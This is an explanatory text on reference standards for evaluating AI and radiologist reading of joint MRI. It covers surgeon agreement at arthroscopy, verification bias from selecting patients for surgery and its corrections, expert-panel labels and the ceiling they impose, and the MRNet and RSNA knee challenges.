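Researchers usually measure agreement between surgeons by showing them the same arthroscopic videos. In *Multirater agreement of arthroscopic meniscal lesions*, Dunn, Wolf and colleagues (2004) asked surgeons to describe meniscus tears and choose a treatment. In *Do orthopaedic surgeons agree on the willingness-to-randomize young patients with meniscal tears*, Snoeker, Poolman and colleagues (2026) asked surgeons in the Netherlands and Sweden whether they would trim a tear, repair it or leave it alone. In *Multirater agreement of arthroscopic grading of knee articular cartilage*, Marx, Connor and colleagues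 (2005) used videos of cartilage damage. In *Reliability in arthroscopic grading of cartilage lesions*, Spahn, Klinger and colleagues (2011) instead had four surgeons inspect the same patients' knees one after another during the operation.

Shoulder surgeons sort SLAP lesions with the Snyder classification, which runs from type I, a frayed edge, to type IV, a displaced tear that extends into the biceps tendon. *The Snyder Classification of Superior Labrum Anterior and Posterior (SLAP) Lesions* (Ahsan, Hsu and Gee, 2016) reviews three video studies of the classification, including Wolf's. In *Intraobserver and Interobserver Reliability of the Snyder and Expanded SLAP Classification System* (Hahn, Holmberg and colleagues, 2023), surgeons received the patients' MRI scans along with the videos. For the hip, *Arthroscopic classification of intra-articular hip pathology demonstrates at best moderate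 interrater reliability* (Emmons, Christoforetti and colleagues, 2021) tested surgeons who had helped devise the grading systems and had trained on them together.

| Study | What the surgeons judged | Surgeons | Cases | Kappa between surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | Features and treatment of meniscus tears | 7 | 18 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Snoeker and colleagues | Choice of operation for meniscus tears | 27 | 19 | 0.38 |
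| Marx and colleagues | Knee cartilage damage | 6 | 31 | 0.34 to 0.87 |
| Spahn and colleagues | Knee cartilage damage, live | 4 | 16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Gobezie and colleagues, in Ahsan and colleagues | SLAP type | 73 | 22 | 0.75 |
| Jia and colleagues, in Ahsan and colleagues | SLAP type | 5 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Wolf, in Ahsan and colleagues | SLAP type | 11 | 50 | 0.39 |
| Hahn and colleagues | SLAP type | 20 | 20 | 0.31 |
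| Emmons and colleagues | Features of the hip labrum and joint lining | 5 | 29 | 0.38 to 0.54 |

Some of the low kappas look worse than the raw agreement behind them. The surgeons in Dunn and colleagues' study agreed on a tear's depth 80% of the time (kappa 0.46) and on its type 73% of the time (kappa 0.63). The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement on depth but only 27% on type. Chance agreement is high when one answer fits most of the cases.

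Every meniscus in the meniscus studies was torn, which is a bigger limitation for anyone scoring an AI. The studies measure whether surgeons agree on the kind of tear or what to do about it, not whether they agree that there is one. Even so, three surgeons in Snoeker and colleagues' study skipped one or two videos because they felt unable to judge the tear.

Javed and colleagues (2002) come closer to the yes-or-no question in *Interobserver variations in intra-articular evaluation during arthroscopy of the knee*. A trainee and then a consultant examined each of 78 knees, and a third person recorded their findings separately. The findings differed by 20% overall. That figure combines the menisci, the ACL, the cartilage and the examination under anaesthesia, so it doesn't show how often meniscus tears were missed. The trainees' inexperience probably explains part of the difference.

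In the shoulder studies, surgeons sometimes disagreed about whether a labrum was normal or abnormal. When Jia and colleagues put normal labra and type I fraying in one group and types II to IV in another, agreement among their five specialists had a kappa of 0.65. Ahsan and colleagues also describe a study of 20 patients in which surgeons only had to call the top of the labrum normal or abnormal, and they agreed about 60% to 70% of the time. Surgeons disagree partly because some people are born with a gap under the labrum, which Ahsan and colleagues say surgeons have no well-described way to tell from a SLAP lesion. Some of the look-alikes that mislead readers of MRI can therefore mislead surgeons during arthroscopy too.

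Agreement on cartilage was much lower in the live study than in the video studies. Marx and colleagues combined two neighbouring grades in their main analysis, which would have raised agreement. A video also gives every surgeon the same view, whereas Spahn and colleagues' surgeons each had to steer the camera and feel the surface. They had most trouble telling intact cartilage from cartilage that had only softened, and shallow damage from deep. A surgical reference normally comes from one surgeon operating live, so video studies may overstate how repeatable it is.

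### A tear on MRI that the surgeon did not find

Suppose a radiologist and an AI both report a tear at the back of the medial meniscus, but the surgeon describes the meniscus as intact. Such conflicts are not unusual. In the Zurich study, the AI had five false positives for the medial meniscus, and at least one of the two radiologists also reported a tear in four of them. In *Hip pathology*, one MRI reader reported labral tears in five of the 15 hips that had none at arthroscopy, and the other reported them in four.

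One reason to think the MRI was wrong is that the surgeon examined the meniscus itself. The radiologist and the AI agreed with each other, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both used the same images. The Zurich AI was also trained on labels taken from radiologists' reports, so it may have picked up their habits. Signal inside a worn meniscus can come so close to the surface that it appears to reach it and is mistaken for a tear. A loose reading rule makes this mistake more likely. *Diagnostic accuracy of Magnetic Resonance Imaging* counted a single abnormal image as a tear, whereas the rule for MRNet required two slices. If the surgeon had read the MRI report, they presumably looked for the tear, and not finding it after a search is much stronger evidence against it than simply not mentioning it.

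The argument that the arthroscopy missed the tear depends on where the tear was. The front portals give the poorest view of the back of the medial meniscus, and even a surgeon who expects a tear can probe only what the instruments reach. The phrase "medial meniscus intact" doesn't show whether the surgeon looked behind it. The surgeon's confidence would also be weak evidence, because surgeons in the video studies often changed their minds about the same recording.

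A video of the spot where the MRI shows the tear would decide the matter. If the probe presses on that spot and the surface holds, the MRI was wrong about a surface tear, though there may still be a change inside the meniscus. If the camera never reached the spot, the surgical finding can't count against the AI, and researchers should label that part of the meniscus "not seen". Radiologists who know neither the surgical finding nor the AI's output could also reread the scan. A signal that reaches the surface on only one slice is much weaker evidence of a tear than one that reaches it on four.

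A few such knees can change the result of a small study. If surgeons had missed a real tear in all four of the Zurich knees, the AI's specificity for medial tears would be 97% instead of 88%. Ni and colleagues show a different false positive, in which their AI was probably wrong. It detected a SLAP lesion on the scan of a 21-year-old man, but none was found at surgery or in the human reading of the scan.

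### How to improve a surgical reference

The simplest improvement is to shorten the time between the scan and surgery. A joint has little time to change if surgery follows within six days, as in the shoulder study, but many hospitals could not schedule it so quickly.

A fixed reporting form helps prevent missing entries. The surgeons in that shoulder study filled in a standard questionnaire, and Fritz and colleagues' hospital required detailed findings for every compartment of the knee. The form should have a line for each structure, including the normal ones, and let the surgeon enter "not seen" as well as "intact". It should also record which portals the surgeon used, so researchers can tell whether anyone looked at the back of the meniscus.

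Other people can check the report against video. In *Linking meniscal pathology to Baker's cyst formation*, researchers reviewed recordings to establish the type and location of each meniscus tear. But recordings vary in quality. For *Reliability of a new arthroscopic discoid lateral meniscus classification*, senior surgeons selected the 50 clearest and most systematic of 119 submitted videos, so the measured agreement may be higher than it would be with ordinary footage. Videos are more useful as a reference when the surgeon follows the same route every time and keeps the probe in view on each part of the meniscus.

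The operating surgeon can rarely work without the MRI, but a second surgeon who has not seen it can grade the recording. This second surgeon should grade every video or a random sample, not just those where the AI and the operation report disagree. If researchers review only the disagreements, they can overturn errors counted against the AI but will miss any errors it shares with the report, so its measured accuracy can only stay the same or rise.

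## How selection for surgery distorts measured accuracy

Surgeons rarely put a camera into a joint unless an examination or a scan has already given them a reason to. A surgical reference therefore exists mostly for people who seemed likely to have a lesion. Researchers often start with patients who had surgery and look back at their scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Meniscal Tears* (2025) drew its patients from surgical logbooks, which don't include people whose scans looked normal and who were sent home with exercises.

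Verification bias distorts accuracy figures from operated patients if the reading under evaluation, or something linked to it, affects who has surgery. Case mix also distorts these figures, because people who have surgery tend to have larger tears than others with the same complaint, and few have a normal joint.

### Verification bias in 1,000 knees

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 knees have a torn meniscus, and a radiologist reads the MRI scans with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. The radiologist reports 240 of the 300 tears, misses 60, and reports a tear in 70 of the 700 intact knees. Surgeons then operate on 60% of the knees with a positive reading and 10% of those with a negative one. For simplicity, assume the surgeons correctly identify whether each meniscus they inspect is torn.

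| | Torn: all | Torn: operated | Intact: all | Intact: operated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reading | 240 | 144 | 70 | 42 |
| Negative reading | 60 | 6 | 630 | 63 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 700 | 105 |

A researcher who has data only on the operated knees calculates a sensitivity of 144/150, or 96%, and a specificity of 63/105, or 60%. This sensitivity is too high because 54 of the 60 tears the radiologist missed were never operated on, so they dropped out of the calculation. The specificity is too low because 567 of the 630 knees the radiologist correctly called intact also dropped out, while most of the false alarms stayed in.

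### The Begg and Greenes correction

Selection for surgery did not distort the share of positive readings that were correct. Among operated knees with a positive reading, 144 of 186 (77%) were torn, the same share as among all 310 knees with a positive reading. Begg and Greenes based the first correction for verification bias on this fact in 1983. Using it requires the reading for every knee, including those that surgeons did not operate on.

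The researcher first applies the share of torn knees among operated positives to all the positives: 144/186 × 310 = 240 torn knees, which leaves 70 intact. The same step for the negatives gives 6/69 × 690 = 60 torn knees and 630 intact. These are the counts for the full 1,000 knees, so the usual formulas now work:

Corrected sensitivity = 240 / (240 + 60) = 80%

Corrected specificity = 630 / (630 + 70) = 90%

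The correction assumes that among knees with the same reading, surgeons are no more likely to operate on a torn one than on an intact one. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, treat the unoperated patients' surgical findings as missing data and call this assumption "missing at random". Extended versions of the correction allow the chance of surgery to depend on other recorded facts, such as age or symptoms.

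The assumption is doubtful for knees. A surgeon who operates despite a negative scan usually has a reason, such as a knee that locks, which may itself point to a tear. Suppose surgeons were twice as likely to operate on a torn knee with a negative reading as on an intact one. The same 6 torn and 63 intact knees would then represent about 31 torn and 659 intact knees, and the true sensitivity would be 88%, although the correction would still give 80%. If surgeons were half as likely to operate on the torn knees, the true sensitivity would be 68%. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou in which the researcher tries a range of plausible ratios and reports the highest and lowest results.

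### Larger tears and few normal joints

Case mix can distort the figures even if nobody looks at the reading before deciding on surgery. Suppose half of the 300 tears are large and half are small, and an AI finds 95% of the large ones and 65% of the small ones, or 80% overall. Surgeons who haven't seen the AI's output operate on 60% of the large tears, because those knees hurt or lock more, and on 20% of the small ones. The operated group then has 90 large tears and 30 small ones, so the AI's sensitivity in that group is 87.5%.

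That figure is correct for people who have surgery, but wrong when a developer quotes it for everyone who has a knee scan. Selection can also change specificity, probably lowering it, because the intact menisci that surgeons see are often in painful or worn knees, whose scans are harder to read than those of healthy knees.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated this kind of selection for a medical AI with a true sensitivity and specificity of 75%. When easy cases were more likely to have a known answer, both figures came out at 85%. When hard cases were more likely to have one, both came out at 63%. Selection that depended only on whether the patient had the condition left both at 75%. So a high share of torn knees among surgical patients does not by itself distort sensitivity or specificity, but both are distorted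 if the torn or intact knees that surgeons see are easier or harder cases than the ones they don't.

A shortage of normal joints also makes estimates of specificity imprecise. *Is MRA an unnecessary expense* tested MR arthrography (MRI after contrast fluid is injected into the joint) in 90 patients who had surgery for unstable shoulders. The surgeons found a labral tear in 83 of them. The scan was negative in the other seven, so its specificity for any labral tear was 100%, but the confidence interval ran from 65% to 100%. In *MRI Versus Arthroscopy in the Detection of Glenoid Labral Tears* (2026), 43 of 50 patients had a tear at arthroscopy, which again left seven shoulders to estimate specificity from.

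### When a radiologist's reading decided who had surgery

Most AI evaluations with a surgical reference are retrospective. Researchers collect old scans and operation reports, then run an AI that was not in use when the patients were treated. The surgeons had acted on the original radiologist's reading, so verification bias affects the AI's measured accuracy only to the extent that its errors correlate with that reading.

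Suppose an AI reads the same 1,000 knees and is as accurate as the radiologist, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If it errs on the same knees as the radiologist, its measured sensitivity and specificity will be distorted in the same way. If its errors are independent of the radiologist's, it flags 80% of the tears the radiologist reported and 80% of those the radiologist missed, so its measured sensitivity stays at 80% even though selection for surgery excludes most of the missed tears.

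A real AI is likely to fall between these two cases. Suppose it flags 204 of the 240 tears that the radiologist reported (85%) and 36 of the 60 that the radiologist missed (60%). It also flags 28 of the 70 intact knees that the radiologist called torn and 42 of the other 630. Its true sensitivity and specificity are still 80% and 90%, but among the operated knees they appear to be 84% and 80%.

| Among operated knees | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
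|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 96% | 60% |
| AI with unrelated errors | 80% | 90% |
| AI with partly overlapping errors | 84% | 80% |
| AI with identical errors | 96% | 60% |

Selection raises the radiologist's measured sensitivity by 16 points. If surgery depends only on the radiologist's reading, the AI's measured sensitivity rises by 16 points multiplied by the difference between the share of tears it flags among those the radiologist reported and the share it flags among those the radiologist missed. The AI flags 85% of the reported tears and 60% of the missed ones, so its sensitivity rises by 16 × 0.25 = 4 points, from 80% to 84%. The difference between the two shares can't exceed 100 percentage points, so under this condition selection can't inflate the AI's sensitivity by more than it inflates the radiologist's.

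A comparison can therefore mislead in both directions. The AI and the radiologist are equally good in every row of the table, but the radiologist appears to miss fewer tears and the AI appears to lead to fewer needless operations. Even an AI with a true sensitivity of 90%, and errors unrelated to the radiologist's, would appear to miss more tears than the radiologist, with a measured sensitivity of 90% against 96%, when it really misses half as many. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by asking other radiologists to reread the scans, since they did not decide who had surgery either. However, their errors probably resemble the original radiologist's more than the AI's do, so some of the distortion would remain.

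The same thing happens when researchers compare two kinds of scan. In *Comparative reliability and diagnostic performance of conventional 3T magnetic resonance imaging*, a hip study, 39 of 68 patients had arthroscopy. For ethical reasons, the surgeons knew the results of the MR arthrogram, but they did not know those of the conventional MRI. The arthrogram could therefore influence who had surgery, while the conventional scan could do so only through findings that also appeared on the arthrogram.

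Breast screening offers evidence on a much larger scale. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran an AI on 249,402 old mammograms from southern Denmark. Two radiologists had originally read each mammogram, with a third settling disagreements, and only the women they recalled had further tests at that point. The researchers set the AI's cut-off so that its sensitivity matched the first radiologist's (63.6% and 63.5%), but the two differed in which cancers they flagged. Of the cancers found after a recall, the first radiologist had flagged 84.9% and the AI 79.1%. Of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, the first radiologist had flagged 7.0% and the AI 22.6%.

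When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI overtook the radiologists, with a sensitivity of 35.9% against 31.5%. Some of those cancers were probably not visible on the first mammogram, which would help explain why both figures fell so far. But the change in ranking fits the knee example. Women with a positive AI result whom the radiologists had not recalled got no work-up at the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the original comparison may favour the radiologists.

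Selection in the training data can also make an AI less accurate. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had had an invasive heart test, to predict which patients would then have a blocked artery treated. The models' AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. For untested patients, the researchers had to use a different outcome, serious heart events within 30 days, and the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

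Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors send some patients with a normal-looking ECG for testing because of worrying symptoms or blood results. Those patients often do have heart disease, so a model trained only on tested patients can learn that a normal-looking ECG is a bad sign. The change in outcome may account for part of the drop, but the researchers also produced the effect in a simulation where the outcome stayed the same. A knee AI trained only on surgical patients could learn something similar from patients who had surgery because their knee locked, even though the scan looked normal.

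### Operating on a random sample

The cleanest remedy is to choose at random which patients with a negative reading have surgery. Vincken (2010), in *MRI of the knee cost-effective use*, reports a Dutch study of 430 patients aged 16 to 45 that did this. Everyone with a positive MRI was to have arthroscopy, and the 209 patients with a negative MRI were randomly assigned to arthroscopy or to treatment without surgery. The target condition was an injury that needed arthroscopic treatment, and the surgeon's decision whether to treat was the reference standard.

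Of 200 patients with a positive MRI who had the operation as planned, 179 needed treatment and 21 did not. Of 93 with a negative MRI, 13 needed treatment and 80 did not. Uncorrected, these counts give a sensitivity of 179/192 and a specificity of 80/101. Since only about half of the patients with a negative MRI had been assigned to surgery, the researchers doubled the 13 and the 80, which changed sensitivity to 179/205 and specificity to 160/181. They made the same correction for each structure.

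| Target condition | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury needing arthroscopic treatment | 93.2% | 87.3% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Medial meniscus tear | 90.4% | 84.1% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| Lateral meniscus tear | 74.7% | 69.5% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Complete ACL rupture | 75.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% | 94.5% |

The shifts are smaller than in the invented example because surgeons operated on 44% of the patients with a negative scan, compared with 10% in the example. In an ordinary hospital, where few such patients have surgery, the distortion could be much larger.

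This design led to 80 arthroscopies that found nothing to treat. Ethics boards at the three hospitals approved the study, and every patient had examination findings that suggested a need for arthroscopy. Surgery would be hard to justify for somebody with a normal scan and a normal examination, who would face the risks of anaesthesia and infection only to help measure the scan's accuracy. Patients can also refuse surgery, as 11 of the 105 assigned to it after a negative scan did. If those who refuse have milder symptoms, the sample is no longer random.

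Some researchers operate on every patient they scan, which removes verification bias but not the effect of case mix. Vincken describes two such studies. Specificity was 93% in a study of 50 mostly male military personnel and 65% in a study of 47 patients with suspected knee injuries. With so few patients, chance may explain much of the gap, but the groups also differed. Case mix also limits the Dutch figures, because the study excluded 183 people whose examination did not suggest a need for surgery.

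Once a hospital starts using an AI, the AI's output can affect who has surgery, and the full distortion then applies to its own measured accuracy. Corbin and colleagues studied this problem with models that advise doctors to skip laboratory tests whose results are predictable. When doctors follow the advice, the easy cases have no test result to compare with the model's prediction. In simulations, this lowered the measured AUC by up to 20% although the models had not changed. They proposed withholding the advice at random in a small share of cases and giving those cases extra weight. This is much easier to defend than choosing patients for surgery at random, but in a knee clinic it would only stop the AI from influencing who has surgery. There would still be no surgical findings for patients whose surgeons decided not to operate.

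### A different standard for unoperated patients

Researchers can instead keep the surgical reference for operated patients and usually use an expert reading or a period of follow-up for the rest. Every patient then has a reference result, but the results differ in quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and warns that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

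Surgeons did not operate on 745 of the 1,000 knees, of which 124 had a positive reading and 621 a negative one. Suppose an expert rereads those 745 scans and agrees with the original radiologist every time. The 54 missed tears among them now count as intact menisci that the radiologist read correctly, and the radiologist's apparent sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity to 94%. The equally good AI with unrelated errors has an apparent sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 85%, because every disagreement with the expert about an unoperated knee counts as an error under the mixed standard, even when the AI is right about whether the meniscus is torn.

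Follow-up avoids that dependence on the images. In PIOPED, a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the lung's arteries after an injection of dye. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up, which showed no sign of a clot. That makes sense for a condition that tends to become apparent if doctors miss it, but not for a torn meniscus, which often causes no symptoms.

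*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), on AI that predicts neurological recovery, uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is known and, separately, experts' judgements for patients whose treatment made the outcome unknowable. A knee study could likewise report separate pairs of figures for operated patients and the rest, so that readers would not mistake agreement with an expert radiologist for agreement with surgical findings.

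### Weighting by the probability of surgery

If researchers can estimate each patient's chance of having surgery, they can weight operated patients to also represent similar patients who did not have surgery. In the 1,000 knees, those with a positive reading had a 60% chance of surgery, so each operated one counts 1.67 times (1/0.6). Those with a negative reading had a 10% chance, so each operated one counts 10 times. This gives the same answer as the Begg and Greenes method, but the estimated chance of surgery can also account for age, symptoms and examination findings. In simulations by Corbin and colleagues, such weights brought sensitivity estimates of 85% and 63% back to 75%.

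The researchers knew the probabilities in their simulation, but a hospital has to estimate them. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) notes that the method works only if those estimates are right and the records capture any way in which surgery depends on the disease. Weighting also can't help with the kinds of patients surgeons never operate on, because no operated patient resembles them.

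In an AI evaluation, the weights in the Begg and Greenes formula have to come from whatever decided surgery, which is usually the original radiologist's reading, even though the AI is the test under evaluation. For the AI with partly overlapping errors, weights based on the radiologist's reading correct the apparent sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 80% to the true 80% and 90%. Weights based on the AI's own output would give 63% and 92%, with the sensitivity further from the true value than before correction.

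Even the right weights can depend on very few patients. *Verification bias* (2011), a review of studies on MRI of the meniscus, reanalysed data on an MRI sign of bucket-handle tears, in which part of the meniscus flips into the middle of the joint. Surgeons had operated on 45 of the 136 knees with the sign but only 26 of the 2,120 without it. The correction cut the sign's sensitivity from 91% to 27% and raised its specificity from 79% to 99%. Surgeons had found four tears in the 26 operated knees without the sign, and the correction counted each about 82 times. The corrected sensitivity had a standard deviation of 46.5 percentage points, so the 27% is almost worthless as an estimate. It also implies that the full group had 444 bucket-handle tears, though surgeons had seen only 43. More probably, surgeons chose those 26 knees because they had strong symptoms, which would break the method's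 assumption that they were representative of all knees without the sign.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much one patient can change an estimate of sensitivity corrected for verification bias. In their hypothetical screening study of 500 people, 40 of those with a normal scan have a biopsy. If two of the 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 77%, and if only one does, it is 87%. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the reference test and the true AUC was 0.750. The corrected AUC was right on average, but in single studies it commonly ranged from 0.577 to 0.860.

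Many published studies don't report enough data to correct for this bias. All 39 meniscus studies in the 2011 review included patients without surgical confirmation. Nine acknowledged that this might bias their results, and only seven gave enough data to check. One of the seven showed definite bias, two showed none, and in the other four, whether there was bias depended on how common tears were. For the basic correction, a study of a radiologist's readings has to report only how many unoperated patients had positive and negative readings. A study of an AI has to report those counts for the original radiologist's reading and split the operated patients by both that reading and the AI's.

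## What an experienced radiologist's reading can and cannot confirm

A radiologist can read every scan, whether or not the patient later has surgery. In the example of 1,000 knees, surgeons inspected 255, but experts could read all 1,000, including the many normal joints that surgeons never open. Selection for surgery would then no longer distort the figures.

Expert reading is also fast enough for labeling test sets. The nine clinicians whom Bien and colleagues compared with MRNet took just over three hours on average to review 120 knee exams, or about a minute and a half per exam. At that pace, three specialists could each label a test set of that size in an afternoon, whereas a surgical reference for the same knees would take 120 operations. For a training set of 4,400 exams, one reader would need about 110 hours, and longer with more findings to check, so developers usually train on labels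 taken from radiology reports and reserve expert readings for the test set.

The case for expert reading is strongest when the target condition is a tear visible on MRI. The images contain everything needed to decide whether such a tear is present, and a radiologist can decide this directly by applying a written rule to them. A surgeon looking inside the joint can't tell whether abnormal signal reached the surface of the meniscus on two MRI slices. Arthroscopy doesn't show bone bruises, so a reading of the scan is the only practical standard for them.

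A radiologist who finds no tear has confirmed only that the images show none. Even an expert cannot find a torn meniscal root or a ramp lesion that left no visible sign on the scan.

### From routine reports to adjudicated readings

Labels extracted from radiology reports are the weakest form of expert reading. They inherit the original radiologist's omissions and habits, and converting the prose into a yes or no for each finding adds more errors. Kooklan tested two ways of extracting labels from the RSNA challenge reports against the experts' answers. Labels from a rule-based program had an average AUC of 0.776, while those from the language model Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.892.

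A fresh reading by one expert is better because the expert looks for every finding on the researchers' list and applies their definitions, so nobody has to guess what an omission means. The labels still reflect the expert's own errors and habits, though, and with only one reader the researchers can't tell how much these affect the labels.

A majority vote removes some of these slips. If three experts each read 90% of scans correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will be right on 97.2% of scans. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right on 90%, no better than one reader. Real panels probably fall in between, since radiologists learn the same signs and the same look-alikes can mislead them.

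In the strongest form, two experts read each scan independently and a third, the adjudicator, settles their disagreements. With the same invented numbers, the first two are both right on 81% of scans, both wrong on 1%, and disagree on 18%. If the adjudicator is right on 90% of the disputed scans, overall accuracy is 97.2%, the same as with the vote, because the third reader breaks the ties in both designs. Adjudication does better only if the third reader responds to knowing that these scans are hard, by looking longer or weighing the reasons for each answer. If that raises the adjudicator's accuracy on disputed scans to 95%, overall accuracy is 98.1%. The adjudicator doesn't see the 1% of scans that both readers got wrong.

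All of this depends on the readers being independent, which they are not if they discuss the scan before writing down an answer or start from the same report. The three specialists who set the standard for MRNet could see the original reports, the patients' clinical histories and any follow-up exams. This information may well have made their answers about the tissue more accurate, but it also means they were judging more than the scan. MRNet had only the images, so it could be marked wrong for missing something that became clear months later.

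### How far radiologists agree on knee MRI

In *MRI of the knee*, Krampla, Roesel and colleagues (2009) had 11 radiologists independently read 52 knee scans and compared the readings with what surgeons found. The correlation between readers was 0.60 for meniscal tears and 0.37 for cartilage lesions, with the ACL in between. The researchers had defined the diagnostic criteria beforehand, so a lack of definitions doesn't explain the disagreement. Developers of knee AI still cite the study to show that radiologists disagree, as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) do in *Interpretability and Individuality in Knee MRI*.

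Four of the 11 readers had read MRI for more than five years and the other seven for three to five. The less experienced readers made more errors on most criteria, but more experience did not bring closer agreement. Of the 52 scans, 22 came from 1.0-tesla machines, which are weak by current standards. Neither agreement nor the number of false reports depended on field strength, so the weak scanners may matter less than they seem to, although only ten scans came from the strongest machines.

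Bien and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement on the 120 MRNet test exams among the three specialists and among the nine clinicians. The clinicians, seven general radiologists and two orthopaedic surgeons, read the exams once with MRNet's output and once without. Kappa is not directly comparable with Krampla's correlations.

| Kappa between readers | Three specialists | Nine clinicians alone | Nine clinicians with MRNet |
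|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ACL tear | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Meniscal tear | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The kappa for "any abnormality" is low partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement. About 83% of the exams were abnormal, so two readers would agree on about 71% by chance, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 86%. The specialists agreed about menisci much more closely than the clinicians did. This may be because of their expertise, but they could also see the original report, which the clinicians could not.

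People who see the same suggestion tend to converge on it whether it is right or wrong, so the last column doesn't show that MRNet made the clinicians more accurate. With MRNet's help, the clinicians' specificity for ACL tears rose by a statistically significant 4.8 percentage points. For meniscal tears, sensitivity rose by 5.2 points and specificity fell by 0.6, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

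Even with a kappa of 0.75, the specialists disagreed on many exams. That kappa implies that any two of them agreed about the menisci on roughly 87% of the exams. With three readers and two possible answers, either all three pairs agree or only one does, so the specialists must have been unanimous on about 81% of the exams. The other 23 or so were decided by two-to-one votes, and each of those labels would have been reversed if one specialist in the majority had changed their mind.

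Agreement on cartilage can be far lower, though the evidence is limited. In *Interobserver Reliability among Radiologists and Orthopaedists in Evaluation of Chondral Lesions*, two radiologists and two orthopaedic surgeons assessed six knee scans. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 between the radiologists and from −0.13 to 0.29 between the surgeons.

### High agreement does not establish accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurate readers can be, because when two give opposite answers about a tear, one must be wrong. Pairs of MRNet specialists disagreed on about 13% of the exams, so on average each specialist was wrong about at least 6% of the menisci, whatever the correct answers were.

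Expert readers can agree perfectly and still miss tears. Suppose 40 of 100 knees have a torn meniscal root, but 10 of the tears are not visible on the scan. Two excellent readers both report the 30 visible tears and call the other 70 knees intact. Their kappa is 1, but their sensitivity for torn roots is 75%. A third excellent reader would miss the same 10 tears, so adding one would change neither figure.

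*Reliable labels, uncertain meaning* found that MRI readers agree closely about root tears, but only one study has checked their readings against arthroscopy. In that study of 192 knees, MRI had 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity for radial tears. In a larger study of 419 knees, readers agreed with a kappa of at least 0.86, but the researchers reported no accuracy figures.

The only existing check is encouraging, but it covers one kind of root tear, and the larger study's kappa does not show whether its readers would have done as well. An AI trained to match those readers could reach a kappa of 0.9 with them, and its accuracy for torn roots would still be unknown.

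### The ceiling

A test that uses an expert's reading as the reference standard cannot show that an AI reads scans better than the expert, because it counts the AI as wrong whenever the AI is right and the expert is not. Suppose the expert misreads ten of 100 scans. An AI that reads all 100 correctly would score 90%, while one that copies the expert, mistakes included, would score 100%.

This ceiling applies to comparisons with the radiologists who set the standard. An AI can still outscore other radiologists, and the result is meaningful if readers accept that the standard-setters are right more often than those radiologists. Bien and colleagues scored MRNet and seven general radiologists against three specialists. The general radiologists matched the specialists on 85% of the exams for meniscal tears and 92% for ACL tears, while MRNet matched them on 73% and 87%. If MRNet had scored higher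 than the general radiologists, Bien and colleagues could have concluded that it read more like a specialist than they did, but not that it read better than a specialist.

A better panel makes fewer errors, but it still marks a perfect AI wrong on the scans the panel misreads. If a three-person vote is right about 97% of scans, a perfect AI scores 97%. Statistical models that estimate the true diagnosis from several imperfect readers can be more accurate than a vote, but they need assumptions about how the readers' errors are related.

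The labels used for testing limit the performance that can be measured, but an AI can outperform the labels it was trained on. In Kooklan's analysis of the RSNA data, a public image model trained on report labels matched the experts on effusion with an AUC of 0.957, while the report labels had an AUC of only 0.820. A likely reason is that many radiologists mention only larger effusions. A model trained on their reports learns to give higher scores to knees with more fluid, so a small effusion that the radiologist left out will still score above a dry knee. If researchers had tested the model against the reports, they would have counted the unreported effusions it found as false positives.

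Comparing an AI's agreement with the panel to the agreement among the panel's members gives a rough idea of how close the AI is to the limit of what the panel's labels can measure. For meniscal tears, MRNet's published sensitivity and specificity imply a kappa of about 0.45 with the specialists' vote, far below the 0.75 among the specialists, so debatable labels can't explain most of its errors there. For ACL tears its kappa was about 0.73, close to the specialists' 0.80, and a higher score might have meant only that the AI had become better at imitating those three specialists.

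Bien and colleagues named the lack of surgical ground truth as one of the study's main limitations. The Stanford ML Group still used the same 120 exams as the hidden test set for a public competition, which is now closed. The leaderboard lists six models, all submitted in 2019, and Stanford's own baseline ranks first with an average AUC of 0.917. Models were scored on how well they matched the three specialists' readings.

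### The RSNA 2026 knee challenge

The RSNA challenge had the same basic design on a larger scale. RSNA collected the exams from 19 sites, with reports in a dozen languages. Only 58 of the 4,407 training exams came with expert labels. According to Kooklan, two musculoskeletal radiologists and an adjudicator set those labels for 12 findings. Entrants submitted programs that scored each test exam from the images alone, and the organisers ranked the programs by their average AUC across the 12 findings.

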